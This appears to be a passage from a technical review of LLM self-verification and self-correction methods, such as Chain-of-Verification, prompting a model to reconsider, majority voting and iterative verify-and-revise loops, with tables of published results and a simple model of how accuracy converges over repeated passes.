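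By a rough calculation, a check that is right 70% of the time is enough to produce the reported gain. Suppose 170 of 1,000 listed names are right, and the check reaches the correct verdict on 70% of the right names and 70% of the wrong ones. It keeps 119 right names and 249 wrong ones, for a precision of 32%, the same as the factored variant achieved. The match is partly coincidental, because a wrong answer can still lead to the right verdict. If the model wrongly says that Clinton was born in Denver, the check still correctly removes her from the New York list.

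The same check would be a poor tradeoff for a model that drafts well. On a list of 1,000 names that is 90% right, it would delete 270 right names along with 70 wrong ones, raising precision from 90% to about 95%. A model that good would also answer the check questions better, so it would lose fewer right names than this estimate suggests.

The form of the check question also matters. The researchers compared three kinds on the harder list task, where the draft's precision was 0.12.

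| Check questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed template (does this name answer the question?) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better than yes/no questions only when the draft was hidden, probably because a yes/no question contains the claim it tests and so shows the model part of the draft again. The test had only 55 questions, so a three-point difference is weak evidence by itself, but ChatGPT's replies show the same problem. It correctly gave July 29, 1957 when asked for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's date of birth, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the Washington hospital where he was actually born. The sentence-by-sentence system of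 Varshney and colleagues also used yes/no questions, but its model could answer them from search results.

### Recognizing a fact and producing it

A verification pass without outside evidence can work only if the model is better at checking facts than at writing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how that difference arises in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether each model could produce the answer ("What is the cure?"), accept the right answer when shown it, and reject a wrong one.

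The models learned to reliably judge answers for a while before they could produce them. More training on the same facts usually closed this gap. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to generate the old answers collapsed while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly.

The difference also appears in much larger models. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort gave the right score half the time. When asked yes or no whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it drafted 100 scores and checked each this way, at those rates it would throw out 44 of the 50 wrong scores and 10 of the 50 right ones. Of the 46 scores left, 40 (87%) would be right.

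That supports the premise of CoVe, but the model would reject 44 wrong scores without being able to supply the right ones, so it could only delete them or abstain. The estimate is also probably optimistic, because Davidson and colleagues chose which wrong scores to test, and a model may be less likely to reject its own mistakes.

CoVe's preferred open questions don't use this ability. "Where was Clinton born?" is a generation task by Davidson and colleagues' definition, and it helps because it is easier than the original task. When the user asks for a single fact, there may be no easier version. For example, an open check on the score of a basketball game repeats the original question, so the model is likely to give the same answer.

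Yes/no questions have a different weakness when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a fact and then on an updated version of it. When the models produced the answer themselves, they gave the new one, but in yes/no tests they said yes to both versions. A yes/no check would therefore pass an outdated claim that an open question might have caught. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 have a milder form of this problem with real updates. When asked whether a song held a given place on the Billboard chart in a given week, they were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later.

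More reasoning did not close the gap between generating and verifying. It made OpenAI's models more likely to answer yes to both correct and incorrect statements.

### Tests on newer models

The most direct later test of CoVe found little or no benefit. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the factor+revise variant on two sizes of Llama 3.1. They scored long answers to four sets of prompts with VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter model. "Search first" means the model read ten retrieved passages before it wrote.

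| Prompts | Draft only | CoVe | Search first | CoVe with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 49.5 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 38.2 |

CoVe alone lowered the score on three sets and raised it slightly on the fourth. The smaller 8-billion-parameter model did worse on all four, by 4 to 19 points. Chen and colleagues explain that CoVe often produced shorter answers with high precision but much lower recall.

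The change in scoring method may explain most of the contrast with the 2023 results. For biographies, VeriScore gives full recall only to an answer with at least 43 supported claims. Under that rule, the approximate counts for Llama 65B give the draft 56% precision and 22% recall, for an F1 of 31, and the factor+revise version 71% precision and 20% recall, for an F1 of 32. The two programs count claims differently, so this conversion is rough, but it reduces a gain of more than 15 points to about one point, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found on the newer model.

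Neither score is neutral, because FActScore measures only precision and VeriScore's F1 favors long answers. Chen and colleagues prompted for as many details as possible. They were also promoting a rival system, and they used an adapted public version of CoVe instead of the original code.

On short answers, where length matters less, the gains are small or hard to interpret. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) averaged results over several models on about 100 questions per dataset in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts, CoVe raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0%, but telling the models to reason step by step gave 83.3%. On common-sense questions, CoVe lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5%.

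Tie and colleagues' most striking result is on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. But GPQA offers four choices per question, so random guessing would score 25%. An initial accuracy below that suggests that the first answers failed for some reason besides missing knowledge, such as a format the grader couldn't read. A second pass could have fixed that without correcting any facts. The paper's text also reports a gain of 23.2 points, while its table shows 18.9.

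The strongest models in any of these tests also gained little. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models on chemistry. Without tools, CoVe reduced the share of wrong molecular formulas from 21.7% to 18.8%, while errors about crystal structures went from 5.8% to 6.0%. A pass that looked up the formulas in a public database and gave the model the correct value cut formula errors from 22% to 4%.

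The errors were concentrated in recently reported compounds, where a model has the least knowledge to draw on. For these compounds, 58% of the formulas were wrong, compared with none for well-known compounds. Breaking an answer into smaller questions can't recover a formula that the model never learned. GPT-5.5 initially got only 1% of the formulas wrong, so there was almost nothing to fix, even with the database.

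### Adding retrieval to the check

Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested retrieval as the obvious next step. In Chen and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on all four sets when it could consult retrieved passages while answering the check questions. But it scored higher still when it read passages before writing and skipped the verification pass, so these results favor searching first if a system can search.

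A verification pass can still slightly improve a system that already answers from retrieved documents. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, tested this on 100 list questions from the collection that Dhuliawala and colleagues used for their harder list task. Gemini 1.5 Pro read 40 retrieved documents and proposed candidates. A separate prompt then judged each candidate using only the documents cited for it. As in factored CoVe, this prompt left out the rest of the first answer, but the model checked each candidate against documents instead of relying on memory.

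| System | F1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval with a basic prompt | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Retrieval with a prompt that asks for evidence and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a separate check of each candidate | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The better first prompt added 14 points, and the separate check added two. Unusually for a verification pass, the check raised recall slightly more than precision. This is probably because it also reconsidered candidates that the first answer had listed but rejected, so it could restore right names as well as remove wrong ones. The two-point gain may be noise, since there were only 100 questions. When the prompts also asked for free-form reasoning before the structured answer, adding the check lowered F1 on the same questions from 0.76 to 0.74. On 28 simpler questions, the check lowered F1 from 0.75 to 0.74 without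 that reasoning and raised it from 0.69 to 0.72 with it.

Scales and colleagues also had to correct the answer key. They judge that a third or more of the errors reported in earlier work on these 100 questions came from incorrect or debatable reference answers. The older list results for CoVe were scored against a similar key, so some names marked wrong in 2023 may have been right.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) reports a much larger gain, a 28% improvement in accuracy, from combining CoVe with repeated retrieval for engineering questions. All nine numbers in its main results table also appear in the 2023 CoVe paper, where they are results for other methods and datasets. The 2025 results shouldn't count as independent evidence until someone explains the overlap or reproduces them.

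### Training a model to run the check itself

Developers can also train a model to follow a similar procedure. In *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic language models, the model learns to write an initial answer, ask and answer a reworded version of the question, revise, judge whether its answers agree, and then either respond or abstain. Some training examples contain false intermediate answers, so the training skips those stages to avoid teaching the errors. The model writes all the stages in one sequence, so the draft is still visible when it answers the reworded question, as in joint CoVe. If the check fails and the model can't produce a better answer, it can abstain.

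*Do I Really Know?* (2026) tests this kind of training on models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the training reduced wrong answers while keeping substantially more right ones than a competing method for teaching models to abstain. The smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their own answers agreed, and the researchers suggest that a stronger outside model may have to make that comparison.

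## Asking a model to reconsider without new evidence

Chain-of-Verification gives the model new questions to answer. A simpler method, called "intrinsic" self-correction, shows the model its own answer and asks it to reconsider, with no search results, tools or hint about whether the answer was right. This takes only an extra prompt or two, and several papers in 2023 reported large gains from similar methods. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated some of those experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that the gains came from something other than self-correction.

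### What a second look did to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Huang and colleagues used three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported improvements. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, CommonSenseQA has everyday questions with five options each, and HotpotQA requires linking facts, which the models had to recall without documents. After the model answered a question, the researchers prompted it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then asked it to answer again in light of the problems it had found. They ran up to two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 questions from each of the first two sets, and both models answered 100 from HotpotQA.

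| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping once the answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, linked facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
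| GPT-4, linked facts | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Accuracy never rose without the answer key (the last column). In one of the math problems, Terry eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems, it reported a nonexistent mistake, multiplied the daily cost by 15 instead of 30, and changed its answer to $37.50. Accuracy collapsed on common-sense questions for a similar reason. The wrong options are usually somewhat plausible, so a model that has just criticized its first choice can easily find another to switch to.

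"Find problems" implies that there are some, so the researchers also tried more neutral prompts on two other models. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its math accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. With the same prompt, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds. No prompt in the paper improved accuracy, but how much it fell depended heavily on the model and the wording.

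Results for newer models are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports results for 29 open-weight models. One revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading-comprehension questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In a separate experiment on the reading questions, Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded revision prompts. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one.

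Revision can lower a model's accuracy even when the model changes few of its right answers. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if more than about 87% of the initial answers are right. The model had started with 89% right, so it broke 159 answers and fixed only 122.

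### Stopping with the answer key

The last column of the table shows results from the procedure used in the earlier papers that Huang and colleagues were checking. After each attempt, the experimenters compared the answer with the correct one and stopped if it matched. The model therefore could never change a right answer to a wrong one, so its break rate was zero by design. A system in real use can't follow this procedure because it doesn't have the correct answer to compare against.

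On multiple-choice questions, using the answer key to decide which answers to revise can raise accuracy a lot, even if the revisions are random guesses. If the model guessed among the options not yet ruled out, the first guess would be right a quarter of the time and the second a third of the time, so two rounds would fix half of the errors. GPT-3.5 would go from 75.8% to 87.9% on the common-sense questions, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 would go from 82% to 91%, but it reached only 85.5% by reviewing, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

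### Voting among the same number of answers

Huang and colleagues' procedure uses three model calls for one round and five for two, so it is natural to compare it with a majority vote among several independent answers, a method called self-consistency.

Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, with voting among the same number of independent responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated every problem in the GSM8K test set. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. One round of debate, which takes six responses, raised accuracy to 83.2%, while a vote among six independent responses reached 85.3%. After a second round, with nine responses in total, debate stood at 83.0% and voting at 88.2%. Debate's advantage over a single answer seems to have come from collecting several answers rather than from the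 copies' criticism of one another, since voting was more accurate without any criticism.

The more recent *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared methods using the same number of generated tokens, which is a fairer measure of computation than the number of responses. Two well-known revision methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, were less accurate than voting on math problems with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder problem set, voting over 16 samples raised accuracy from 67.9% to 74.4% but used 16 times as many tokens as one answer.

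Voting is therefore the baseline to beat on questions with short answers. It is harder to apply to a biography or a report, because the samples are worded differently. It also fails when the samples share a mistake, as they did with the "Irish architect" Rory Byrne. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that majority-vote accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

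### Gains that came from a weak first attempt

Revision can also seem more effective than it is when the first prompt is unclear. Self-Refine tested a model on writing text that used all of 20 to 30 given words, and reported that revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. The first prompt never clearly said that the text had to include every word, while the feedback prompt asked which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and the original revision step then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

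In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found flaws of this kind in much of the literature up to May 2024. In some Self-Refine experiments, the worked examples in the first prompt contained wrong labels, while the revision prompts were sound. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a test of self-correction should start from the best first answer developers can get using every instruction, tool and document available to the revision step. They also call for comparisons with strong alternatives, such as voting, that use a similar amount of computation.

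By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model improving its own best answers on general tasks just by being prompted to criticize them. They place the bottleneck in the criticism. Models can usually repair an answer when they get reliable feedback, but they are poor at producing that feedback themselves. They allow two exceptions:

- tasks whose answers split into parts that are easier to check than to produce, for which they cite Chain-of-Verification
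- tasks whose answers are easy to verify, such as combining four given numbers to make 24, where anyone can redo the arithmetic

A weak first attempt probably also explains the largest math gain in Zhang's study. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision. It corrected 381 wrong answers but got 44 wrong that it had first answered correctly, which was 19% of its correct first answers. The starting score is strangely low for that model. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, a Qwen model with less than a fifth as many parameters scored 70.1% on the same test in a single attempt. Revision may have made up for a problem in the first attempt, such as a bad answer format or a tight length limit.

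### Logic problems and expert questions

The most developed defense of self-correction is that its value depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested it on newer models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Their six benchmarks were logic problems, a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks called BBEH, expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. Pooled across models, revision significantly raised the score on every benchmark. (Not every model gained on every one. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.)

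The logic problems show the clearest effect. Each gives a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and the model must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. The paper's example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution may take a long search, but verifying one only requires checking each condition. The expert questions are multiple-choice, and most don't allow such a check. The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions.

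| Task | Model | Fixed | Broken | Kept right | Kept wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Logic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 6.4% |
| Logic | DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 78.2% | 6.8% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 60.3% | 16.7% |
| Logic | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Expert | Mistral Large | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 81.5% |
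| Expert | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 78.0% |
| Expert | DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 71.5% |
| Expert | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15.5% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% |
| Expert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.56% | 9.32% | 24.84% | 55.28% |

On the logic problems, no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro corrected all of its few errors. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points. Its percentages correspond to 161 questions. It corrected 17 answers (16% of those it initially got wrong) and changed 15 from right to wrong (27% of those it initially got right), for a net gain of two.

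The other four models gained more on the expert questions, between 2.5 and 7 points, because they had so few right answers to lose, at most 16.5% of the total. They did not revise more carefully, since each abandoned more than half of the answers it had right. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses, so there was no particular reason for a model to keep them.

The prompts gave revision an unfair advantage. On BBEH, the first prompt demanded just a short answer or a letter, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. On the logic problems, only the second prompt instructed the model to check each condition in turn. Stav and colleagues say they made sure that the revision prompt added no new information about the task, but permission to reason is still an advantage. They did not test a better first prompt on its own or compare revision with voting. The low break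 rate on the logic problems is still convincing, because one would expect it when a model can confirm that an answer is right.

Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate BBEH's 23 types of task by how much reasoning each requires and how easily someone could verify an answer without looking anything up. Revision helped more on tasks that scored higher on either scale, with rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of verification. Arithmetic with times and dates gained 12.7 points on average and counting objects gained 10.1, while questions about sports lost 2.5 and movie recommendations lost 4.3. Part of this pattern may come from the prompts, since tasks that need reasoning should benefit most when a model is allowed to reason only during revision.

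### Whether stronger models fix fewer of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested whether stronger models make errors that are harder to fix, using three older models and 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li gave each model its own wrong solutions and asked it to verify them and correct any errors. In another condition, the model first tried to locate the faulty step and then received its own guess as a hint.

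| Model | Right at first | Errors fixed | Errors fixed with its own hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, fixed the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its fix rate (6% to 35%) includes both of the other models' rates. Li attributes the pattern to stronger models making "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes. That is plausible, but the models classified their own errors. The classification also evidently covered only some of DeepSeek's errors, since the reported percentages (44, 33 and 22) can't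 come from all 30.

Li writes that the hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed three more errors with them than without. The hints roughly halved the fix rates of Claude and GPT-3.5. A bad hint could easily do harm by directing the model to a correct step. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' view that feedback is the weak point.

A more serious limitation is that Li had the models retry only their wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would have made wrong. DeepSeek had 470 right answers and fixed five wrong ones, so its accuracy would have fallen if the prompt had made just six of the 470 wrong, or 1.3%. GPT-3.5 could have lost 45 of its 332 right answers, about 14%, without its accuracy falling. The study's error-detection rates also cover only wrong answers. GPT-3.5 labeled 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect, but a model that labeled every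 solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

### Doubting an answer without having a better one

To revise usefully, a model has to detect which of its answers are wrong and produce better ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) examined these two abilities separately for recalled facts, using 7,227 trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered each question and rated its confidence in words. A new prompt then showed it its answer and asked it to judge that answer correct or incorrect with a single letter, then answer the question again.

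Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and that of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. The significance test for Gemma implies that it fixed roughly 310 wrong answers (about 17%) and broke roughly 40 right ones (less than 1%). It broke so few because it rarely rejected an answer, approving 98% of its right answers but also more than two thirds of its wrong ones.

The model's judgments of its own answers predicted fairly well when it would change them. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had just judged incorrect, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct. When it stated lower confidence, it rejected more answers and so changed more. But only about a third of the changed wrong answers became right, and the model's judgments did not predict which ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.52 at separating successful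 changes from failed ones, and the strength of the model's correct-or-incorrect verdict scored 0.53.

A model may have low confidence in its first answer because it has a better one available or because it knows almost nothing about the subject. It is right to doubt the answer in either case, but it can supply the correct one only if it has a better answer available. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, where someone may recognize that a name is wrong and still be unable to recall the right one. They also found that a probe reading Gemma's activations just after the first answer could partly predict which changes would succeed. It scored 0.61, which is better than chance but too weak to be a reliable guide.

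Another of their experiments shows that successful revision depends heavily on whether the model knows the right answer. They gave Gemma wrong answers written by another model and described them as a candidate's. When Gemma changed one of these answers, its new answer was correct 83% to 89% of the time, depending on how plausible the wrong one was. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly on its own, so it usually had a right answer to fall back on. A model usually has no such answer when it reviews its own errors.

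### How far the defense reaches recalled facts

The argument that self-correction depends on the task is persuasive for logic, and probably for arithmetic and other problems where the model can redo the work. Self-correction does little for a claim like "Inger Valbak discovered two comets". If the draft had her graduating before she was born, the model could notice the contradiction on review. But one comet and two comets are equally consistent with the rest of the biography, so the model can't work out the correct number by reasoning.

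The results mostly agree that reconsidering without new evidence does not improve factual accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were no more accurate after reconsidering facts they had recalled for HotpotQA, and the newer models became less accurate on sports questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got two more expert questions right, but that is too few to show whether reconsidering helped, and those questions test reasoning as well as knowledge.

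Gemma's gain of 3.7 points on trivia is the main evidence that asking a model to reconsider can improve its accuracy. The sample was large and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the first prompt forbade reasoning or explanation, while the second let the model write freely. Its second answers often contained reasoning and hedging. Kumaran and colleagues did not test how the model would have done if it had been free to reason the first time. The scoring may also have favored the second answers. GPT-4o judged both sets, and its verdicts matched a simple search for the correct answer 93% of the time for the first answers but only 84% for the second. A judge may credit a long reply that mentions the right name among others.

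When a model marks its answer to a factual question as incorrect, abstaining may be more useful than trying again. Gemma marked about 640 of its answers as incorrect, and about 540 of those were wrong. Replacing them all with "I don't know" would have lowered wrong answers from about 24% of the total to 17%, and right answers from 75.5% to about 74%. Revising left 20.8% wrong but raised right answers to 79.2%. Abstaining would have left in place all of the 1,200 or so wrong answers that Gemma marked as correct, and revising fixed only about 100 of those.

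## What further passes add

If one verification pass raises accuracy, the second has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it could make wrong. If every pass corrects the same share of wrong answers and makes the same share of right answers wrong, accuracy rises less with each pass.

### Where repeated passes lead

Let $p_t$ be the accuracy after $t$ passes. If every pass fixes a share $f$ of the wrong answers and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, the one-pass formula becomes

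$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-b) + (1-p_t)f$$

Accuracy stops changing when the fixes and breaks cancel out, which happens at $p^* = f/(f+b)$. This is the same number as the break-even accuracy for a single pass. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides shows that each pass multiplies the remaining distance to it by $1-f-b$, so

$$p_t = p^* + (1-f-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy $p_0$. For the hypothetical pass that corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, the limit is about 86%.

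| Passes | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% | 92% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 85% | 86% |

Ten passes raise the weak system's score by 25 points and lower the strong system's by 9, leaving the strong system barely ahead.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models, asking each question again for five rounds. The curve they predicted from the rates in a single round closely matched the accuracy in all five. When they chose Llama3-8B's first answers to set its initial accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same value. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on math problems, accuracy fell towards a limit below where it had started.

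GPT-4's math accuracy in the study by Huang and colleagues follows the same pattern, falling from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. If GPT-4 fixed wrong answers and broke right ones at constant rates, its accuracy would level off near 85%, though this is a rough extrapolation from 200 questions. The rates can't be determined from the first drop alone. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that GPT-4 started with only 9 wrong answers, so it could have fixed anywhere from 0 to 9 of them and broken between 8 and 17 right ones. Constant rates would imply about 3 fixed and 11 broken.

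The rates often won't be constant, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers each have a 60% chance of being fixed in any pass, and the rest have no chance. The first pass fixes 30% of the wrong answers, the second fixes 17% of those left, and the third fixes 8%. Li retried only wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 had fixed 68% of its errors by the third round, slightly more than the 61% its first-round rate would predict. DeepSeek leveled off at 20% after one round, whereas a constant rate would have given 42% after three. That fits Li's idea that strong models make deeper errors, though the sample is small. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accuracy rarely kept rising after the first round or two, and often just fluctuated slightly.

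### Checking the answers that failed the last check

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop called Thought-ICS. The model writes its solution one step per paragraph, and the loop then runs up to ten times.

1. The model judges whether its final answer is right. If it accepts the answer, the loop ends.
2. If not, it identifies the first faulty step. If it can't find one, the loop also ends.
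3. The system deletes that step and everything after it.
4. The model writes a new continuation from the steps that are left.

The tests covered eight open models and 540 problems in math, science and common-sense reasoning. When step 1 used an answer key to judge the answers, the loop raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points, depending on the model. When the models judged their own answers, the loop corrected 10.8% of the wrong ones but made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only about three points, from roughly 51% to 54%.

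These two rates imply an illustrative limit of about 73% (0.108/0.147). They describe a whole run of up to ten rounds, so accuracy would approach 73% only if someone kept restarting the entire loop on its own output and the rates stayed constant. Within a run, the rates change because the verifier's performance changes.

On the first check, the models accepted 89% of the right answers and flagged 55% of the wrong ones. Across all rounds, they accepted 75% of the right answers and flagged 76% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues found that the models became steadily worse at recognizing the right answers still being checked.

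Selection could lower the share of right answers the verifier accepts on later passes, even if the verifier never got worse. Accepted answers leave the loop, so the right answers that remain are the ones the verifier has wrongly rejected. Suppose there are 1,000 right answers, and the verifier accepts 98% of the 800 that look straightforward and 50% of the 200 that look odd. It accepts 884 on the first check. Of the 116 left, 100 are odd ones. If all 116 are still right at the next check, the verifier accepts only about 57% of them.

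The same process removes the wrong answers that the verifier accepts and leaves the ones it can detect, which would explain why it flagged a growing share of the remaining wrong answers. This selection may not be the whole explanation, since the loop also rewrites answers between checks and adds newly corrected ones to the pool.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a check modeled on factored Chain-of-Verification, with up to five questions per solution. On average, this raised the share of wrong answers flagged on the first check from 55% to 59%, while the share of right answers accepted stayed at 89%. Results varied widely between models. Qwen-14B went from flagging 21% of its wrong answers to 52%, while the smallest Llama model dropped from 77% to 54% but rejected far fewer right answers.

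The best version of the loop gained 6.1 points on average. It combined this check with feedback, so the model could see why it had rejected an answer when rewriting it. Going by the study's published scores, a majority vote among ten independent answers gained about 8 points over a single answer. Voting would have taken about as many extra tokens as this version of the loop (roughly 12,000 per problem), and it did better for six of the eight models.

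The exceptions were OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models, which gained 16 and 22 points from the loop. The researchers had turned off these models' usual hidden reasoning so that every step would be visible. The larger model solved 28% of the problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, on its first attempt and 83% after the loop. Much of that gain probably came from the extra chance to reason, so it is weak evidence of what the loop would add to a model that had reasoned fully the first time.

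### Two different checks on the same answer

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had much better results on competition math. Its system checks each answer in two directions. The backward check tests whether the answer satisfies the conditions in the problem, for example by substituting it into the equations. The forward check goes through the solution claim by claim. Both can use software for algebra and exact arithmetic, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the model's own calculations.

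The system runs the backward check first and, if the answer passes, the forward check. If the answer fails either check, the system revises the solution and discards any earlier pass, because that pass applied to a different answer. Sometimes it rates the check itself as inadequate and revises the check instead. It stops when the same answer has passed both checks, or after four checks in total.

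The researchers ran seven model configurations on 170 problems, producing 1,190 answers, of which 543 were right at first. BiVerify fixed 261 of the 647 wrong answers (40%) and broke 22 of the right ones (4%). It also fixed another 27 wrong answers but later made them wrong again.

| Stage | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| First answer | 45.6% |
| After two checks | about 62.6% |
| After up to four checks | 65.7% |

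The first two checks produced about 85% of the gain. Later checks still helped overall, but accuracy dipped slightly for some models, and Zou and colleagues warn that these checks can over-correct.

BiVerify's break rate was about the same as that of Thought-ICS, but its fix rate was almost four times as high, which puts the implied limit near 91%. The problems and models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning turned on started at 88.8% accuracy, close to that limit, and finished at 88.8% after gaining one right answer on the hardest problem set and losing one on AIME.

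With reasoning turned off, BiVerify raised the same DeepSeek model from 44.1% to 71.2%, but turning reasoning on would have helped it more. GPT-5.4 mini, however, scored higher with BiVerify and no reasoning (70.6%) than with low-effort reasoning and no verification (50.6%). BiVerify also uses a lot of compute, about 28 model calls and 530,000 tokens per problem for DeepSeek without reasoning. The only voting method in the comparison used three samples, so the study doesn't show whether a larger vote using that many tokens would have worked as well.

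### When to stop

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), propose running another pass only while

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the current accuracy. This is the break-even condition again, applied before each pass. At 75% accuracy the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate, and at 95% more than 19 times.

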